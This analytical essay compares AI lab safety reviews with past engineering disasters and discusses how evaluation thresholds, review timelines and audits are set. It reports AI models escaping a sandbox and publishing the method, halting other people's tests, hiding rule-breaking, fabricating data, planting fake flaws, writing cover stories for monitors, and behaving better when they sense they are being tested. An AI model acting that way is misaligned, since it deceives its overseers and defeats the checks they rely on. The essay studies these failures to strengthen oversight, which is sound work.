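Anthropic has changed some of the limits. In one trial, biologists use a model to help them write instructions for reconstructing a difficult virus, and experts count up to 18 critical failures in each set. Fewer failures mean a more dangerous model, and Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 as an important warning sign. In the Opus 4.6 card, it lowered the threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts about what would stop someone in a real laboratory.

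The change made no difference to Opus 4.6, whose users averaged 6.6 failures. Two months later, Mythos Preview's users averaged 4.3, which would have triggered a warning under the old limit but not the new one. Anthropic had not moved the limit in response to that result, and its reason may be sound, since even the best set of instructions written with Mythos Preview had two critical failures. But under the old limit, the company would have had to explain in April why 4.3 was acceptable.

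Anthropic revised another threshold after models had arguably reached it. The threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" a team to make new biological or chemical weapons. In April the company conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already did this by making people more productive, and said it would probably change the wording. By the time it released Opus 4.8 in May, the threshold required a model that could stand in for one of a small number of world-leading specialists.

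Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 calls this a clarification and says its earlier verdicts would hold under either version. The old wording was vague, and the new wording is stricter in one respect, because it covers weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 instead of only those far worse. Even so, Anthropic decided what the old standard had meant while also being the company that had to meet it.

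### Opus 4.7 and its unusual reviewer

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. It had given Mythos Preview a nearly finished draft of its assessment of the new model's behavior, along with relevant internal Slack discussions, and asked whether the draft misrepresented or left out anything important. Anthropic printed the reply in the system card, and *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* quotes much of it.

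Mythos Preview's review described the draft as a fair summary, though with some headline points milder than the details behind them. According to the review, staff had assembled the assessment "under real time pressure", would have liked more time to resolve some open questions, and had less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed, according to All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.

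The main open question was why Opus 4.7 deceived people somewhat more often when researchers suppressed internal activity that seemed to represent the thought that it was being tested. The increase was larger than in earlier models. In some cases Opus 4.7 made up data, and in one kind of case it planted a fake flaw in a codebase after failing to find a real one. Anthropic considered the overall effect modest but "moderately concerning", because some of the model's honesty might depend on its sense of being watched. The company released Opus 4.7 without having fully explained the result.

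It is hard to know how far to trust a review by another Claude model. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads Anthropic's system cards closely, notes in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* (2026) that Anthropic asked only whether the draft matched its internal discussions, not whether the discussions were right. Drake Thomas of Anthropic defended the method as a way to check claims based on information that a company cannot share. The researcher Buck Shlegeris wanted to see how Mythos Preview would respond to summaries that Anthropic had deliberately made unreasonable. Without such a test, it is unclear whether the model would have objected to a bad summary.

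However, the narrow question makes the remark about time more credible, because Mythos Preview had access to what the staff had told each other and didn't have to judge how long a good assessment should take.

### Clearing a model by comparison

Anthropic could assess Opus 4.7 quickly partly because it had just assessed Mythos Preview. As Mowshowitz sums up the reasoning on biological weapons, the company was comfortable with Mythos Preview, and Opus 4.7 was weaker. Anthropic cleared Opus 4.8 partly because it, too, was less capable than Mythos Preview. The *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also compare those models with more capable ones. Because Opus 5.5 had not reached Anthropic's higher thresholds, Anthropic (2026) concluded in the autumn that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had not either.

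Comparing a new model with a stronger one is often a sensible way to assess capabilities. If the stronger model cannot design a new weapon, the weaker one probably can't either, and repeating every expensive trial would be wasteful. For this reason, Anthropic used only automated tests to assess Haiku 5.5's knowledge of biology and chemistry. The FAA approved the 737 MAX partly by comparison with an older aircraft that had been in service for decades. Mythos Preview, however, was nine days old when Opus 4.7 came out, and Anthropic was less confident in its verdict on Mythos Preview's contribution to AI research than in its verdict on any earlier model. A mistake about the stronger model could carry over to every model that Anthropic compares with it.

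The word "capability" also covers many skills. Haiku 5.5 was much weaker than Mythos 5.1 overall but did better on one test of predicting how RNA sequences behave. Sonnet 5.5 scored 167.93 on Anthropic's general index and Opus 5.5 scored 169.12, which is a small difference to base a claim about any particular danger on.

The comparison is least useful for judging whether a model will misbehave, since a less capable model can be more reckless. Anthropic recognizes this and tests each model's behaviour separately. It also considered the extra risks of releasing Opus 4.8 to everyone, since only selected partners had Mythos Preview. But Mowshowitz reports that the same training error affected Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, exposing their written reasoning to the system that grades them. Such an error could teach a model to hide its intentions from anyone who reads its reasoning,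 and comparing these models with each other would not reveal it.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the strongest evidence that its reviewers can affect a release. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a limited group of partners who maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems, rather than putting it on general sale. In *Claude Mythos* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the decision, though he was less confident than Anthropic that the model was well behaved.

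Anthropic says explicitly that its safety framework did not require it to withhold the model, and its formal assessment was that catastrophic risks remained low. People at Anthropic used their judgement and gave up sales that their own rules allowed. That is to their credit, but a different group of executives could have followed the same framework and released the model.

Anthropic also added a check before its staff could use Mythos Preview widely. Previously, staff could start using a new version as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. This time, a team spent 24 hours running about a dozen sets of tests. The team found no sign of dangerous goals and recommended going ahead, and research leaders reviewed the results before allowing the model into the company's coding tools.

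Staff then saw a few dozen significant incidents, mostly with early versions. A tester told one version to escape from a sealed-off computer. It did, and then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. When asked to stop one test, another version also shut down everyone else's similar tests. In rare cases, a version tried to hide that it had broken a rule.

The 24-hour review had missed the worst of this behaviour. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that the short window encouraged testers to focus on the most blatant failures. But more days would not have been enough. The company's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from its coding tool. Even at one in a million, testers would need about three million transcripts to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour should need fewer, but Anthropic's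 automated tests could not reproduce the long working sessions in which this behaviour occurred.

Anthropic plans to repeat the check for future models, with rehearsals and more realistic tests. Nine weeks after Mythos Preview, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Fable 5 had safeguards that Mythos Preview had not needed for its small group of users.

### Can candour repair a weak review?

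Most of the faults described here are public because Anthropic published them. A company that ran the same survey but reported only the final count would look better. Judging AI companies by the number of faults they admit would therefore be unfair, and a rule that punished admissions would soon lead companies to disclose fewer faults.

Being open about missing evidence still doesn't supply it. If the lift inspector had written "400 of 1,000 stops completed" instead of "all within limits", the hospital might have kept patients out of the lift until the crew finished, but only if someone had read the form before the wing opened. Anthropic published the Opus 4.7 card on the day the model went on sale, so customers could use the model cautiously, but nobody outside the company could use the card to argue for a later release.

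Few people can read the cards properly, because the four that Anthropic published between 7 April and 9 June ran to more than 1,000 pages. Mowshowitz warned readers of *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) that he would skim anything that had not changed much, because he had just gone through three similar documents.

The summaries also need checking. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected its summary for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which had described the risk of the models acting against their developers' intentions as "low" when the main text rated it "very low". In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk to low because incidents during cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

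Admitting a problem can improve the next review if the company acts on it, and Anthropic's record of doing so is mixed. It improved its tests after Mythos Preview's early incidents. However, it warned in February about evaluating models under time pressure, and its staff were still short of time in April.

### The slowdown in the autumn

On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The company described the impact as minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model, had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The police complained that it took two months for anyone to detect and report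 it.

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. The delay was meant to give it time to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. Anthropic had also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse, and it planned to try a 14-day wait before using new models in its own capabilities research.

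The six-week delay is as long as any gap between releases in the table since April, and it comes early enough to affect how Anthropic builds the model. It also gives competitors close behind Anthropic time to catch up. Amodei argues that such steps can start a "Race to the Top", because other companies copy responsible practices when they see them attract good staff. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable.

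Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and smaller-scale research continues. Releases are paused until Anthropic's filters are good enough, but Anthropic will decide for itself when they are. Its reviewers will have more time with the next model unless the company uses the extra weeks to prepare several other models.

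## Which dynamics recur at AI labs, and where the comparison fails

Safety reviews at OpenAI and Anthropic have had some of the same problems as the earlier engineering reviews. Five recur: whoever objects has to prove danger, past success counts as evidence of safety, reviewers approve a product because it resembles an earlier one, reviewers depend on the organization they are reviewing, and bad news does not reach the person who signs off.

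The table grades the public evidence for each dynamic. "Clear" means documents or testimony describe the dynamic directly. "Partial" means the evidence is indirect, disputed or limited to one episode, and a dash means there is little or no evidence. The grades are judgements, and a reasonable reader could place several of them one step higher or lower.

| Case | Main pressure | Objector must prove danger | Past success as evidence | Resemblance to an earlier product | Reviewer depends on the reviewed | Bad news misses the signer |
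|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | 24 flights a year | clear | clear | – | partial | clear |
| Columbia | Space station date | clear | clear | partial | clear | partial |
| Starliner | Need for a second capsule | partial | partial | – | partial | – |
| Nimrod | Budget cuts | – | clear | – | partial | clear |
| 737 MAX | Airbus, training costs | partial | partial | clear | clear | clear |
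| SUBSAFE | Delivery dates | – | partial | – | – | – |
| Drug approvals | Review targets | not studied | not studied | not studied | partial | not studied |
| OpenAI | Competition | partial | partial | partial | clear | clear |
| Anthropic | Competition | partial | partial | clear | clear | partial |

Review mostly worked in SUBSAFE, and the programme's only mark in the table is for the complacency that Navy engineers found in the mid-1980s. The drug studies measured dates and outcomes, so they cannot show what happened in meetings. Most of the other cases are included because something went wrong, so the table can't show how often the same dynamics are harmless.

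By these grades, the AI companies look more like Boeing than like NASA. NASA's managers relied too heavily on their years of past flights. Boeing got a changed product approved as a version of an old one, and its own employees did most of the checking.

### The objector must prove danger

Robert Lund's testimony after Challenger is the best evidence of this reversal of the burden of proof, and NASA's engineers faced it again when they wanted pictures of Columbia. The Nimrod safety case failed without such a reversal, because the people who wrote and checked it mostly agreed that the aircraft was safe.

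The evidence from AI companies is partial. Barkett and colleagues write that the burden of proof has shifted in a way "structurally identical" to the shift at NASA. But three of the four works they cite appeared between 2014 and 2018 and deal with AI races or superintelligence in general, so they are not evidence of what happens in a release meeting in 2026. A better example is OpenAI's decision in June 2026 to let its cybersecurity tests continue after an alarm. OpenAI has since adopted the opposite rule for severe alerts.

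Both companies have also acted on doubts without waiting for proof of harm. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview although its framework did not require this. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that researchers and employees fear executives will choose profits over safety. That fear concerns future decisions, and no public record shows an AI company's staff having to prove that a model was dangerous the way Thiokol's engineers had to prove that the cold joint was.

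### Past success counts as evidence

Before the Challenger accident, managers could point to 24 successful shuttle flights, and the Nimrod's defenders could cite 30 years of service. A newly trained AI model has no such history, so anyone arguing from past success has to rely on the record of older models or on test scores.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies do both. They argue that each generation that causes no catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. This is plausible, but the direct evidence is thin. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages in May and June 2026, and testing continued until the agents attacked another company. That fits Vaughan's pattern, though nobody has published a memo arguing that the messages were harmless because they had not yet led to anything. Anthropic's trust in its training methods may be another example, since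 it was one reason the company was comfortable with Opus 4.6 helping to repair its own tests.

Test scores are a poor substitute for a service record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites experiments in which small changes to the format of a request made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20% of the time. A model that passes a safety test could therefore fail the same test if the punctuation were changed.

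### Approval by resemblance

Besides relying on the older 737, Boeing argued to regulators, according to Kroll and colleagues, that the system behind the crashes had performed well in a military aircraft, the KC-46 tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots were not told about. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's tank project made a similar but smaller error when it cited a design as unchanged although the design had changed.

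The AI evidence is strong for Anthropic, which describes such comparisons between models in its system cards. It cleared Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and several later models partly because each was less capable than one it had already assessed. The evidence for OpenAI is partial because it comes from testers who told journalists that the company sometimes cited results from an earlier model.

Boeing compared a more complicated aircraft with a simpler one, whereas Anthropic usually compares a weaker model with a stronger one. Anthropic's approach is safer for judging what a model can do, but not for judging how it will behave. Barkett and colleagues do not list reliance on resemblance among their mechanisms, but it should be included, because each accepted comparison saves a test and so directly helps meet a deadline.

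### The reviewer depends on the reviewed

The FAA relied on Boeing's staff for most of the findings, but it could legally refuse Boeing a certificate. The outside organizations that test AI models can't block a release, and they need the company's permission to examine a model.

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to the study, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers, which is believable because a study of AI research is bound to contain research secrets. METR had secured the right to disclose the redactions, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing,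 but they still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

Money and goodwill alone would not end the dependence. Barkett and colleagues point out that people learn to evaluate advanced models mainly by building them, so the expertise collects inside the companies. A similar shortage of expertise led the FAA to rely on Boeing's engineers.

Anthropic's Alignment Stress Testing team is meant to criticize the company's work from inside. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the group saw it as a formality. Anthropic's critics may well be sincere, but the team's existence does not show how often it changes a decision. Overall, there is strong evidence that AI reviewers depend on the companies they review.

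### Bad news does not reach the signer

OpenAI's July outage closely matches the older cases. The leaders who handled it did not know or did not understand what colleagues had already seen of the agents' message board, just as Michael Teal had not heard of the ten-second test when he approved the more powerful MCAS. The evidence for OpenAI is strong, but it covers only one incident, which was not a release decision.

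The comparison holds only partly for Anthropic, whose system cards show that many doubts did reach the people who approved its models. But those cards are so long that approvers may miss the bad news in them, as happened with Nimrod, where the signers had not read the reports that contained it. Kroll and colleagues warn that a large amount of irrelevant documentation can be worse than none.

Mills also reports that several employees of leading AI companies think their executives no longer appreciate how severe the risks are. Admiral Gehman similarly found that NASA's managers denied schedule pressure that their workers described at length. However, the AI employees are anonymous, whereas Gehman's board could question people at every level. Barkett and colleagues suggest studying the public statements of safety researchers who left OpenAI, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo. Those accounts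 are useful, but people who resign in protest are not a representative sample of the staff.

### What a backlog does to review

Suppose a full review takes eight weeks, one team does all the reviews, and a new model arrives every six weeks. The second model waits two weeks for the team, and each later model waits two weeks longer than the one before. The seventh arrives in week 36 and waits 12 weeks, so its review begins in week 48, when the ninth model arrives.

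The company could cut the review from eight weeks to six. Suppose again that a dangerous behaviour takes testers 60 days to find on average and is equally likely to turn up on any day. Eight weeks of testing would find it 61% of the time and six weeks 50% of the time. The company would save two weeks on every model and get no sign of what it had missed.

The lab could add a second team. Each team would then receive a model every 12 weeks and spend eight weeks on it, so no model would wait. But the lab would need a second set of scarce experts, and with four spare weeks in every 12, they would be an obvious target for savings. Kroll and colleagues recall the old lesson from software management that adding programmers to a project often slows it down because they have more to coordinate. Giving each team its own model avoids much of this, but the teams still have to tell each other what they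 have found.

Alternatively, the company could clear the queue with one team by reusing old results. The team would review every second model in full and spend the four spare weeks checking how the model in between differs from its predecessor. The danger is that the shorter check misses a difference that matters. Suppose that happens one time in ten. If the company later drops the full reviews and clears five models in a row by comparing each with the last, the chance of at least one miss is 41%.

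The backlog of models awaiting review can grow faster as research speeds up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate measures progress rather than the number of models, but if it meant a new model every three weeks, the seventh would wait 30 weeks for a single review team. Keeping up would require three teams, or reviews so short that they found the dangerous behaviour only 30% of the time.

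The eight weeks may not stay fixed either. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's reviews overlap, so they do not follow this simple model. But its frequent releases, reliance on comparisons and staff complaints about time are what one would expect from a company managing a queue.

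### Learning or eroding?

Barkett and colleagues make the most direct attempt to apply Vaughan's theory to AI. They compare Challenger and the MAX with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Operators there had grown used to working around small faults, and when a valve stuck open, they could not tell what was happening in the reactor. From these cases and earlier research, the paper draws four mechanisms: production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and the erosion of independent oversight.

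They argue that mechanisms that appeared separately in the older cases appear together at the AI companies, none of which is much more than ten years old. This overstates the difference, because Challenger had production pressure, false assurance and structural secrecy all at once, and the 737 MAX arguably had all four mechanisms. Their point about the companies' youth is more persuasive. NASA had mature procedures to drift away from, whereas an AI company may be writing the standard while it decides whether a model meets it.

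The paper acknowledges limits to its argument. It cannot prove that drift is happening now, because the full evidence exists only after a disaster. Researchers' departures and repeated policy revisions fit its theory, but they would also fit a company learning under difficult conditions. An O-ring is easier to inspect than a model's behaviour. AI companies are also more aware of their risks than NASA or Boeing was, and the paper mixes companies with states, although the two face different incentives.

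Barkett and colleagues propose tracking revisions to the companies' safety policies to distinguish learning from eroding standards. They expect a company that is learning to revise its policies after new safety findings and to strengthen or qualify its thresholds. They expect a company whose standards are eroding to make revisions after competitors' moves, adopt more permissive language, and further entrench clauses about matching competitors.

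Nobody has yet run this test systematically, and the revisions described earlier give mixed evidence. OpenAI's competitor clause of April 2025 looks like erosion, but its stricter rules of August 2026 look like learning, since they followed a serious incident and came while a competitor pressed on. Anthropic's change to its weapons threshold is harder to classify because it followed the company's own evidence about its models and made the standard narrower in one way and broader in another.

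Timing alone could badly mislead a researcher. If competitors between them launch a major model every three weeks, two-thirds of all dates fall within two weeks after a launch, so most revisions would look like responses to one. More seriously, timing would misclassify the original example of normalized deviance as learning, because NASA raised the tolerable O-ring damage from 0.090 to 0.125 inches after new laboratory tests, not after a rival's launch. The direction of a change is therefore more useful than its timing, provided that someone other than the company decides which changes are permissive.

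### The same disasters without the apocalypse

Kroll and colleagues use many of the same accidents to describe six lessons that the AI industry has not learned: organizations misjudge risk, reward the wrong things, are always in a rush, suppress bad news, assume that a system is safe if its parts are, and blame operators for design faults.

Some of Kroll and colleagues' examples add to the evidence on deadlines. The Navy shortened the overhaul of the submarine Scorpion and left out safety-critical work to get it back to sea faster, and the submarine was later lost. They count Scorpion as covered by SUBSAFE, while the Navy points out that it was never certified. Either way, the Navy had not finished the work the programme called for. When an internal stress test at Silicon Valley Bank showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, its risk department changed the model's assumptions.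 The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after selling bonds at a loss.

Barkett and colleagues worry about an AI failure so large that nobody could recover or learn from it. Kroll and colleagues reject that framing. They think talk of existential risk from hypothetical future systems draws attention away from harm that AI already does, such as when a healthcare algorithm underestimated the needs of Black patients. In their view, AI is not exceptional, even when a complicated system behaves in surprising ways.

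The attack on Hugging Face supports much of this. It depended on a faulty test, missing monitors, exposed passwords and warnings that were not passed on, and a study of the model alone would have missed most of them. But refusing to consider harms that have not yet happened is a poor rule for a safety review. No shuttle flight had burned an O-ring before November 1981, and MCAS had not crashed an airliner before 2018. A reviewer can plan for a rare catastrophe and still care about a biased algorithm. Both need staff and time, though, and Kroll and colleagues are right that one can crowd out the other.

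### How much the differences matter

AI companies differ from NASA and Boeing in ways that reorganizing them would not remove. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology and found that such comparisons can help even when the technologies are very different. The comparisons supply concepts and show which approaches failed, and sometimes the difference is itself the lesson. They cannot show what would have happened otherwise, and each history happened only once. For each difference, the question is whether it makes the warnings from NASA and Boeing more or less serious for AI companies.

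### No stable design or long service record

Aviation engineers can work to a numerical safety target. Levy and Perl give it as no more than one failure in a billion hours for a critical function such as flight control. Testing alone could not confirm this, because it would take about three billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 years. Manufacturers also have to trace each requirement through the design and the code, and they build on decades of experience with similar aircraft.

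Levy and Perl found no major AI rulebook that defines acceptable risk in numbers or explains how to verify it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) asks how developers could apply their criteria for accepting risk consistently enough for outsiders to compare them. A lift inspector with a limit of 30 centimetres can see that someone has moved it to 35. Without a number, a loosened limit is harder to detect, which makes the older warnings more serious for AI labs.

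Numbers would not solve everything, because software can meet its specification and still cause a crash. Levy and Perl note that no airliner crash on record has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main standard. The MAX crashes do not obviously contradict this, because MCAS responded to a faulty sensor as Boeing had designed it to.

### Harm before any release

An AI model can do harm while only its developer is using it. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model could act on its own, as OpenAI's agents did in July. By contrast, a car with bad brakes threatens the public only once someone drives it on the road, as AI Impacts' *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance* points out. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes the same contrast with ordinary products, whose main danger is to the customer.

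The 1986 explosion of the Chernobyl nuclear reactor, which happened during a safety test, is a partial precedent. Kroll and colleagues recount that the test was delayed for many hours, into the night, so that the plant could keep supplying power to factories that had end-of-quarter quotas to meet. The late shift did not recognize that the reactor was in a dangerous state. AI companies routinely face the risk that a test itself causes harm, because they have to run a model to test it.

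Internal use can also be riskier than public use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) explains that internal models often have access to a company's code, security controls and training systems, and that staff may use versions without the usual safety filters. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI says that inside the companies "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan did not name a case, but OpenAI has acknowledged switching off safeguards in the Hugging Face test, and Anthropic has said that its models were running without the monitoring used for public access when they hacked three companies.

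Outsiders know little about who approves the internal use of AI models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) concluded that governance of internal use appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) still found no standard way of reporting on these models. Laws in California and New York require large developers to explain their plans for managing catastrophic risk from internal use, but Delaney and colleagues note that the laws set no minimum standard for those plans. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the rules do not clearly separate exempt "research" from regulated "deployment", so a company could use a model for everyday work and call it research.

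This difference is a strong reason not to rely on a release sign-off. It is also a problem for anyone who simply wants slower releases, because, as *Beware delaying public deployment* warns, postponing only the public release leaves internal use untouched. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's data to estimate that between late February and late September 2026 Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on the company's capability index. For comparison, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are little more than one point apart. Mills reports that people at both companies have discussed keeping future models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

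Internal use does have benefits. Before public release, it let staff at both companies find failures that formal tests had missed. The argument is for reviewing a model before its developer relies on it, as *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes, not for skipping internal use.

### A product that may recognize its tests

Unlike cold rubber, an AI model might behave better when someone is watching. Mills cites researchers who say that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. The unexplained rise in deception when researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's sense of being tested also suggests that a model's behavior may depend on whether it thinks it is being observed.

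Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests without misbehaving. If the tests resemble real use, the formula from Challenger rules out a rate of misbehaviour above about 0.3%. But if the model recognizes nine in ten of the tests and always behaves well when it does, only 100 tests are informative, and the limit rises to about 3%. If it recognizes all of them, the tests set no limit.

This makes the AI case worse than any of the older ones, and more time would fix it only if testers used that time to build tests the model could not recognize. The statistical method that Levy and Perl recommend would not fix it, because it assumes that failures are random. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a model than for a brake, although the findings do not show that every model hides dangerous behaviour.

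### Reviewers that are themselves models

Companies and outside investigators increasingly use AI models to read the evidence. This helps teams that have too little time, as it helped the three people METR sent to OpenAI.

But models can also make many errors. Chan told reporters that the AI tools used to review the Hugging Face agents' records were "super, super unreliable", according to Gioino. A reviewing model from the same company as the model under review may also share its blind spots. Two independent reviewers that each miss one flaw in ten will together miss one in a hundred, but if they both miss the same flaws, they will still miss one in ten.

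This difference eases the shortage of reviewers that weakened the FAA, but it could recreate the FAA's dependence on Boeing in a new form. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) recommends that developers thoroughly understand how they test their systems and establish their safety, even as they automate the work. A team that accepts a model's changes to its test software because it has no time to read them is not following that recommendation.

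### Releases that companies can withdraw

NASA could not call Challenger back after ignition, but an AI company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access to it, change its filters or return customers to an older version. This is the best argument for a shorter review, because a company needs less certainty before making a decision it can quickly reverse.

Withdrawing a model helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. OpenAI needed a week to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face, and two months passed before anyone detected and reported Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. Some harm also can't be undone. Delaney and colleagues warn that if a person or a model makes an unauthorized copy of the model, the developer loses control of it entirely. Drug companies also took unsafe medicines off the market, and authorities grounded the MAX, but only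 after 346 people had died in it.

### Companies that discuss the danger

AI companies publish long accounts of their doubts, which neither Boeing nor BAE Systems did before the accidents, and Barkett and colleagues accept that this difference weakens their comparison. Critics can cite these accounts, and employees can more easily raise concerns in the company's own words. Publishing them may also explain why OpenAI and Anthropic have held back models when their competitors did not.

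Barkett and colleagues reply that knowing about a risk does not prevent drift if the organization keeps the same incentives, and the Columbia accident supports this. Few organizations can have known a disaster better than NASA knew Challenger, yet 17 years later its managers were again asking engineers to prove that a shuttle was in danger.

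## Proposals to protect AI safety review from deadlines

Since awareness of schedule pressure alone did not protect NASA, most current proposals for AI rely on rules and outside checks. Some would set a minimum time between training a model and using it. Others would bring in outside evaluators or give someone inside the company the power to refuse safety sign-off.

### Fixed waiting periods

Anthropic is experimenting with a 14-day wait before it uses each new model that "advances the frontier" in research on making later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait from every leading developer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could extend. His main aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, rather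 than to give testers more time. As described, neither wait would stop a company from selling the model or using it for other work in the meantime.

Anna Wang, who posts as annawang, proposes a rule that protects testing more directly. Whenever a developer saved a checkpoint, a copy of a model in training, it would send an auditor the checkpoint's hash, a short fingerprint computed from all the model's numbers. Changing even one number produces a different hash. For a fixed number of days, the developer could use that checkpoint only for safety testing. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

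The developer could continue training during the wait. Wang worries that if the rule also blocked training, companies would save fewer checkpoints for testing. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early, for example if the developer needed it to counter a model already doing damage.

Testers have complained that OpenAI sometimes gave them a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, and a filed hash would expose that. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that the model an inspector examined is the one a company is using. But a hash covers only the model itself. Better software and tools around the same model can make it much more capable, and these could change after the test without changing the hash.

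### What extra days might find

The table applies the formula used for OpenAI's shorter tests to different waiting periods. The 60-day average for finding a hidden problem is an assumption. Nobody has published a measured figure, so the table also shows results for 20 and 180 days.

| Days of testing | Average of 20 days to find | Average of 60 days to find | Average of 180 days to find |
|---|---|---|---|
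| 7 | 30% | 11% | 4% |
| 14 | 50% | 21% | 7% |
| 60 | 95% | 63% | 28% |
| 90 | 99% | 78% | 39% |

If problems take an average of 60 days to find, two weeks of testing would find 21% of them and 90 days would find nearly 80%. If a model had three such problems, even a 90-day test would have only a 47% chance of finding all three. The last two weeks of that test would find only 6% of the problems, so a company trying to save time would probably cut the end of the test.

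These figures count only days when people are testing the model. If the model sits idle while the safety team finishes another review, the wait achieves very little. More days of testing would also do little to expose a model that recognizes its tests and behaves well in them.

### How a minimum can become a maximum

If the law required a wait of at least 60 days before launch, a company could schedule its launch for day 61. The burden of proof would then shift to any tester who wanted to continue until day 75, who would have to explain why the legal minimum was not enough. The FDA's approvals bunched just before its target dates, and launches could similarly bunch just after a minimum wait ends.

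Wang mentions that the wait could end when the developer meets some condition instead of on a set date. The condition might be that testers have answered every question they listed at the start. Haddon-Cave's remedies after the Nimrod disaster lacked such a condition. A fixed date, however, avoids the risk that people in a hurry will declare a condition met when it isn't. A rule that required both would be harder to evade than either alone.

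Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models in their own research. Outsiders would then see which models the companies were using, but the rule could increase schedule pressure, because a company's researchers would be waiting for each release along with its customers.

### Is 60 to 90 days long enough?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used the group's model to estimate that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. This estimate generously assumes that the waits start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Fourteen-day waits would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

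Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and reached a similar result for superintelligence. They explain that researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

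Both estimates come from one model, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high. The estimates also measure how much a wait slows the whole field, which matters less for protecting a review. A rule that delayed superintelligence by only four months could still give testers two months with each model, if it reserved that time for testing.

None of these rules would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because they all allow testing and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

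### Audits, embedded evaluators and a standards body

Giving reviewers more time does not make them independent. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside audits into four AI Assurance Levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust. At Level 1, which the paper calls the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly judge a particular system. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential material and examine the whole company, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At Level 4, they could rule out any important deception by the company.

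The researchers recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They say Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. No audit available today could therefore be relied on to catch a company that hid unfinished work, as BAE did with the Nimrod. Some of the researchers work for organizations that already evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they know the work well but might also benefit from more of it.

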